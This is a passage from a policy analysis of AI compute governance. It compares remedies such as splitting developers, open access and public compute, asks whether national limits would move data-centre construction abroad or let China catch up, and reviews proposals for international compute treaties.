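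Licensing at release would miss what companies do with a model internally before then, whereas the SAFE AI Act's tests come before internal use. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. But the summaries rely on the developer's own assessment and do not give the state a say in what the model is used for.

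### Breaking up the companies

Governments could reduce this private power in several ways, but most would either give overseers more to watch or lead to more compute.

| Remedy | Who gains power | What an overseer would have to watch | Effect on total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up a developer | New private companies | More developers | Little at first |
| Separating clouds from developers | Independent clouds and developers | More companies, but with two sets of records | Little at first |
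| Equal access to cloud compute | Smaller developers | The same sites, with more users | May rise with demand |
| Publishing model weights | Anyone with enough chips | Many more operators | May rise with demand |
| New public data centres | Governments and researchers | More sites, with direct public access | Rises |

Competition enforcement is slow and isn't designed for oversight. US courts can ban exclusive contracts, block mergers and break up companies, but only to protect competition. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. The judge did not rule on remedies until September 2025, and declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A court could do even less about TSMC, the most dominant company in the chain, because it could not order a second company to master TSMC's manufacturing methods.

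If a court split OpenAI into equal halves, the concentration index for the five largest developers would fall from about 2,200 to 1,800. Each half would have had about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than SpaceX used for its own AI. The split would therefore create two frontier developers, each under pressure to keep up with the other. It would reduce the influence of OpenAI's management, but one more company would have to consent to any agreement to slow down.

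Separating cloud companies from AI developers would help an overseer more. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX now does the same. A cloud provider in this position may learn about a rival's plans or favour its own developers when chips are scarce. The United States dealt with a similar conflict in 1906, when Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

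If Google had to separate DeepMind from its data centres, DeepMind would become a cloud customer, so customer checks would cover it too. But the new cloud company would still own about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Without its own developer to supply, it might rent even more chips to whichever frontier developer paid most, and the leading developers would then take over other users' capacity faster. Google would also lose some of the benefit of designing its chips and models together.

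### Opening access

Open-access rules could apply to chips or to models. A rule for chips would make cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms, so that a startup or university could rent capacity even if a large developer wanted to reserve it. The rule would need exceptions so that providers could refuse customers who fail an identity check. It would also do little about price, since a university offered a thousand chips on the same terms as OpenAI would still have to pay for them.

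Open-weight models go further, because the developer publishes the numbers set in training and anyone with suitable hardware can run or change the model. Outside researchers can then study it without the company's permission, and no company or official can reserve it for favoured users. But publication is irreversible. The Commerce Department was able to withdraw Anthropic's models in June because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If the models had been downloadable, it would have had to find every copy.

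OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies selling closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones. Their commercial interest is a good reason to check their claims about particular models. The stronger argument for treating the most dangerous models differently is that a government cannot recall a published file, which is true regardless of the companies' interests. Accredited researchers could still have access to those models inside the company, without the right to copy them.

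### Public compute

Publicly owned compute would let governments and universities train and test models without a company's consent. The European Union is supporting "AI gigafactories", which are partly publicly funded and designed for about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched Google's TPUv7, which is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, five sites would have the compute of about 1.15 million H100s, close to what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The five sites would need almost a gigawatt at Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, and would cost about $37 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

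All of that would be additional building. Public sites would also fall behind unless governments expanded them as fast as the frontier developers expand theirs, which is threefold or more a year. A government with its own frontier model might be a less reliable overseer, because it would want its own programme to succeed and its military uses to stay secret. Smaller public sites for safety research would carry less of that risk but do little to balance the companies' power.

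Giving public evaluators a share of existing capacity would avoid new construction. One per cent of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025 was about 61,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's figure for the annual cost of a gigawatt site, that capacity would cost roughly $440 million to $660 million a year, depending on the chips' efficiency. If the chips stayed inside the developers' systems, evaluators could use them to test internal models that the companies will not release. The companies could not use those chips for their own research, so the arrangement would slow them slightly.

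A government could also treat each layer of the industry differently. It could leave chip supply and cloud ownership concentrated, which keeps deliveries easy to trace, while giving public evaluators access to the developers and letting a regulator veto the riskiest internal uses. The companies would still be as rich and as able to lobby against the regulator as before.

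## Would limits in one country move the build-out abroad?

The most common objection to national limits is that companies would build the same capacity elsewhere, or that China would catch up while American companies waited. An American regulator could veto what OpenAI builds in Texas, but it would have less authority over a data centre in Abu Dhabi and none over one in Inner Mongolia. How soon companies could build elsewhere or China could catch up depends on how fast other countries can build.

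### What a year's delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built a financial model for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, to find out what decides where data centres go. They want democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states, and they oppose a moratorium. Their model estimates what a hypothetical 100 MW site with Nvidia's GB200 chips would be worth to its owner in ten countries, not including China.

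For each country, the model compares the total cost of chips, construction, power, staff and tax with twelve years of rental income plus a value for the business at the end of that period. Each GB200 initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time. The model discounts future income by about 6% a year, after inflation, which is roughly what capital costs a large technology company.

| Change to a US site | Loss in value |
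|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The site is worth roughly $10 billion, so a year's delay costs about 5.5% of its value. That may seem low for a site that earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. But the model treats the income as late, not lost:

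$10 billion − ($10 billion / 1.06) ≈ $570 million

The cost of delay therefore comes almost entirely from the 6% rate, and a company that pays more for its capital would lose more. A frontier developer would also lose more, because a late data centre can mean a weaker model and fewer customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this effect, but their model values compute at its rental price, so their $550 million estimate fits a company that rents out compute better than it fits OpenAI.

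### Where the projects would go

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first in the model and the United States second. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

But the gaps between these countries are small. The UAE leads the United States by only 3.5%, while 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5%. The model assumes the same revenue everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices, prices in most of the countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue would matter about as much as a three-year delay, so the ranking is a weak guide to where a company would go.

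Building times are a better guide to how soon the capacity would reappear. The table compares the original opening date with the new one if a company starts again abroad on the day a US halt begins.

| Country | Typical time to first operation | Delay to a project not yet started | Delay to a US project one year in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months | None | 10 months |
| United States | 24 months | – | – |
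| United Kingdom | 34 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| South Korea | 40 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Germany | 42 months | 18 months | 30 months |

Moving abroad would let a company open sooner only if the pause at home lasted longer than these delays. A company facing a six-month US pause would open sooner by waiting than by starting again in Britain. A halt that covers half-built sites would delay companies about a year longer than one that covers only new projects, whichever country they choose.

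The real delays are probably longer than these estimates, because the estimates leave out finding land and early planning, and a gigawatt campus is harder to build than a 100 MW site. The company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai after buying the land. A developer that already has a foreign site could move faster. The estimates for countries outside the United States rest on a few projects and the researchers' judgement.

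### Chips under US control

A company that moves abroad still needs chips, and the US government controls the export of most of them. The latest rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, which have long included the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

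American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Under current rules, Microsoft could move a project from Texas to Malaysia without a licence, but would probably need one for the UAE. The US government could therefore block some moves by refusing licences and others by ending the exemption.

If the United States limited data-centre construction at home but not chip exports, construction abroad would speed up. Chip makers would cut prices to sell abroad the chips that American data centres could no longer take. The Moratorium Act's export ban would prevent this.

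### Power, money and war

The Gulf states can approve projects quickly, but their grids are small. The states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The 5.9 GW of unfinished Stargate capacity counts only IT power, and the sites would need 1.2 to 1.4 times as much overall. Running continuously, they would use 62 to 72 TWh a year, or 8–9% of what the Gulf states generate. Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to need more than 100 GW by 2030, which is more than the Gulf states generate in total.

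Europe has more electricity but long queues for grid connections. Developers can avoid the queues by generating power from gas on site, but GE Vernova has already sold all the turbines it can make through the end of 2028. A developer that moved abroad would still order turbines from the same manufacturers.

Money is less of an obstacle to building abroad, because most of the cost of a data centre is computing equipment, which has a similar price everywhere. The Carnegie model assumes that large technology companies pay for sites out of their own cash flow, but most of them now have to borrow, and lenders may charge more for a site in a riskier country.

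The Gulf has become a riskier place for data centres. On 7 March, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a threatening video that showed OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate site in the UAE.

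Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested a short and a long version of the conflict. If a short war delays building by six months and adds modestly to construction and insurance costs, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. After a long war with a one-year delay, it is 7.8% behind and in sixth place. The long-war scenario assumes annual insurance of 1% of the site's capital cost, but a price quoted in the study, $5 million for $100 million of war cover, is equivalent to 5%. If owners had to insure a whole site at that rate every year, even the long-war scenario would be too optimistic.

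### What Horinger shows about China

China has enough land and electricity, but it is short of chips. In Epoch AI's study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% as much as Colossus 2.

Satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone was excluded because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Three of these appeared to be running, because the images showed water vapour above cooling towers or coloured "ghosts" left by moving fans.

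Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the buildings mainly hold the company's Ascend 910C chip, which has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, since reported occupancy in the district is about 76%. That leaves 170 MW for the three working buildings.

The 90% interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so it is small by frontier standards even at the top of the range. It also gets only about 40% as much compute from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion should be the largest site, with 3.7 million, and Horinger would have fallen to about 4% of that.

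But China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents and a projected 388,000 by late 2027, about a fifth of what Google DeepMind's Goodnight site should have by then. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans a site of roughly one gigawatt in the same area, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that the site's first Huawei chips, at least 160,000 of them, are for serving users and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on them.

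Researchers may have missed other Chinese sites, but chip sales put a firmer upper limit on how large such a site could be. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. A secret site containing all of them would still have been smaller than Colossus 2.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Counting only sites in China also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, twelve times Horinger's total, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Information, reports that most of the Nvidia chips available to Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, were abroad and that they were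 vital for training its Kimi K3 model.

The November export rule is aimed at this practice. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so an H100 counts for about 16,000 and the limit is

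12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The licensing limit is equivalent to less than a megawatt of modern AI hardware. Linked data centres count as one, and existing operators above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The forecast of 2.8 million was made before the rule and now looks too high.

This rule depends on who uses a chip as well as where it is. The United States could likewise count its own developers' foreign data centres towards a limit on research compute. A company could not then avoid the limit by moving a project to Finland.

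### Would China catch up?

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei this year. Huawei is mainly short of the fast memory that AI chips need. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei would then produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would produce about 11% as much.

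Huawei could not supply many data centres displaced from the United States either. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

American export policy could change how much compute China has faster than a limit on American building would. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia has since stopped selling to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of the company's chips.

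At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. Suppose the American total froze at that level and China's grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean forecast for the world. China would need

ln(14) / ln(2.25) ≈ 3.3 years

to draw level. This counts only chips that Chinese companies own, so rented ones would shorten the wait.

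The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. According to Parekh, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that it was three to six months, and that it could grow to nine if American companies stopped them from training on the answers of American models. A law that stopped American models from improving could therefore erase the American lead within a year. A halt to construction would not, because American developers could keep improving their models on chips already installed. The concern that China would catch up is a much stronger argument against limits on research than against limits on construction.

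Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a closer race would put more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. If so, a country with a large lead in compute can slow down more easily than its rivals can, while the lead lasts.

### Proposals for common limits

An agreement between countries would directly address the concern that limits in one country would move the build-out abroad. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, would have leading AI states regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits and keep chips from countries that undercut the rules. It would need few members, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

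Other proposals set the limit in FLOP. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggests caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one. Horinger's capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s is already enough to exceed the second limit.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter treaty in 2025, to be led by the United States and China. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring from 10²². Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. That sounds extremely low, but 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach the cap in

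10²⁴ / (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 78 million seconds ≈ 2.5 years

A higher cut-off would let someone break the cap sooner with chips that nobody was watching.

Under such a treaty, each government would have to disclose where its chips are, how many its factories make and what the large computing jobs are for. China would reveal Huawei's output and any smuggled chips, and the United States would expose its companies' trade secrets and perhaps military computing. Secure meters on chips are years away, so inspectors would have to visit the sites.

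The Horinger site gives an idea of what a rival can check without permission. The top of Epoch AI's range for the site's compute is almost four times the bottom, so satellite images could not show whether it was keeping to a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents. But they did show that Huawei had started work on a sixth building and not on the third. Two rivals could check a freeze on construction much more easily than a cap on compute, although either could still put newer chips in old buildings.

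The terms would be harder to settle than the inspections. A freeze at present levels would preserve an American advantage of about 14 to 1, so China has strong reason to refuse it. Equal totals would require the United States to switch off most of its chips.

### Which governments are interested?

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions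 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these reported commitments limits compute. The US government announced its new chip rule just before the Shenzhen meeting, so the two governments are discussing safety while competing for hardware. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chatham House, a British think tank, expects real coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders.

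### What the middle powers require now

Schwab and colleagues use "middle powers" to mean economies that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They examined the rules of twenty such economies, counting the EU as one, on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
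| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Binding duty on developers to evaluate their models | EU only |

The prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a model can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they act. The count gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major law, but it is clear that few of these governments place duties on developers. None of the four areas covers construction or total compute, so a shared limit would need new laws almost everywhere.

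Strict rules in one market may not spread to others. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Others reply that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much.

Many of these governments are competing for data centres. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, Britain promises faster grid connections, and France has announced €109 billion in AI investment. All three would be tempted to welcome projects that the United States turned away.

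A host country can also inspect a site and set conditions for it. Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (박지은, 2026). Such a government could offer faster approval in exchange for oversight, though the data centre would then open earlier. By the Carnegie figures, approval three months sooner is worth about $180 million to the owner of a 100 MW site, far more than it would cost to report its chips and users or to admit inspectors.
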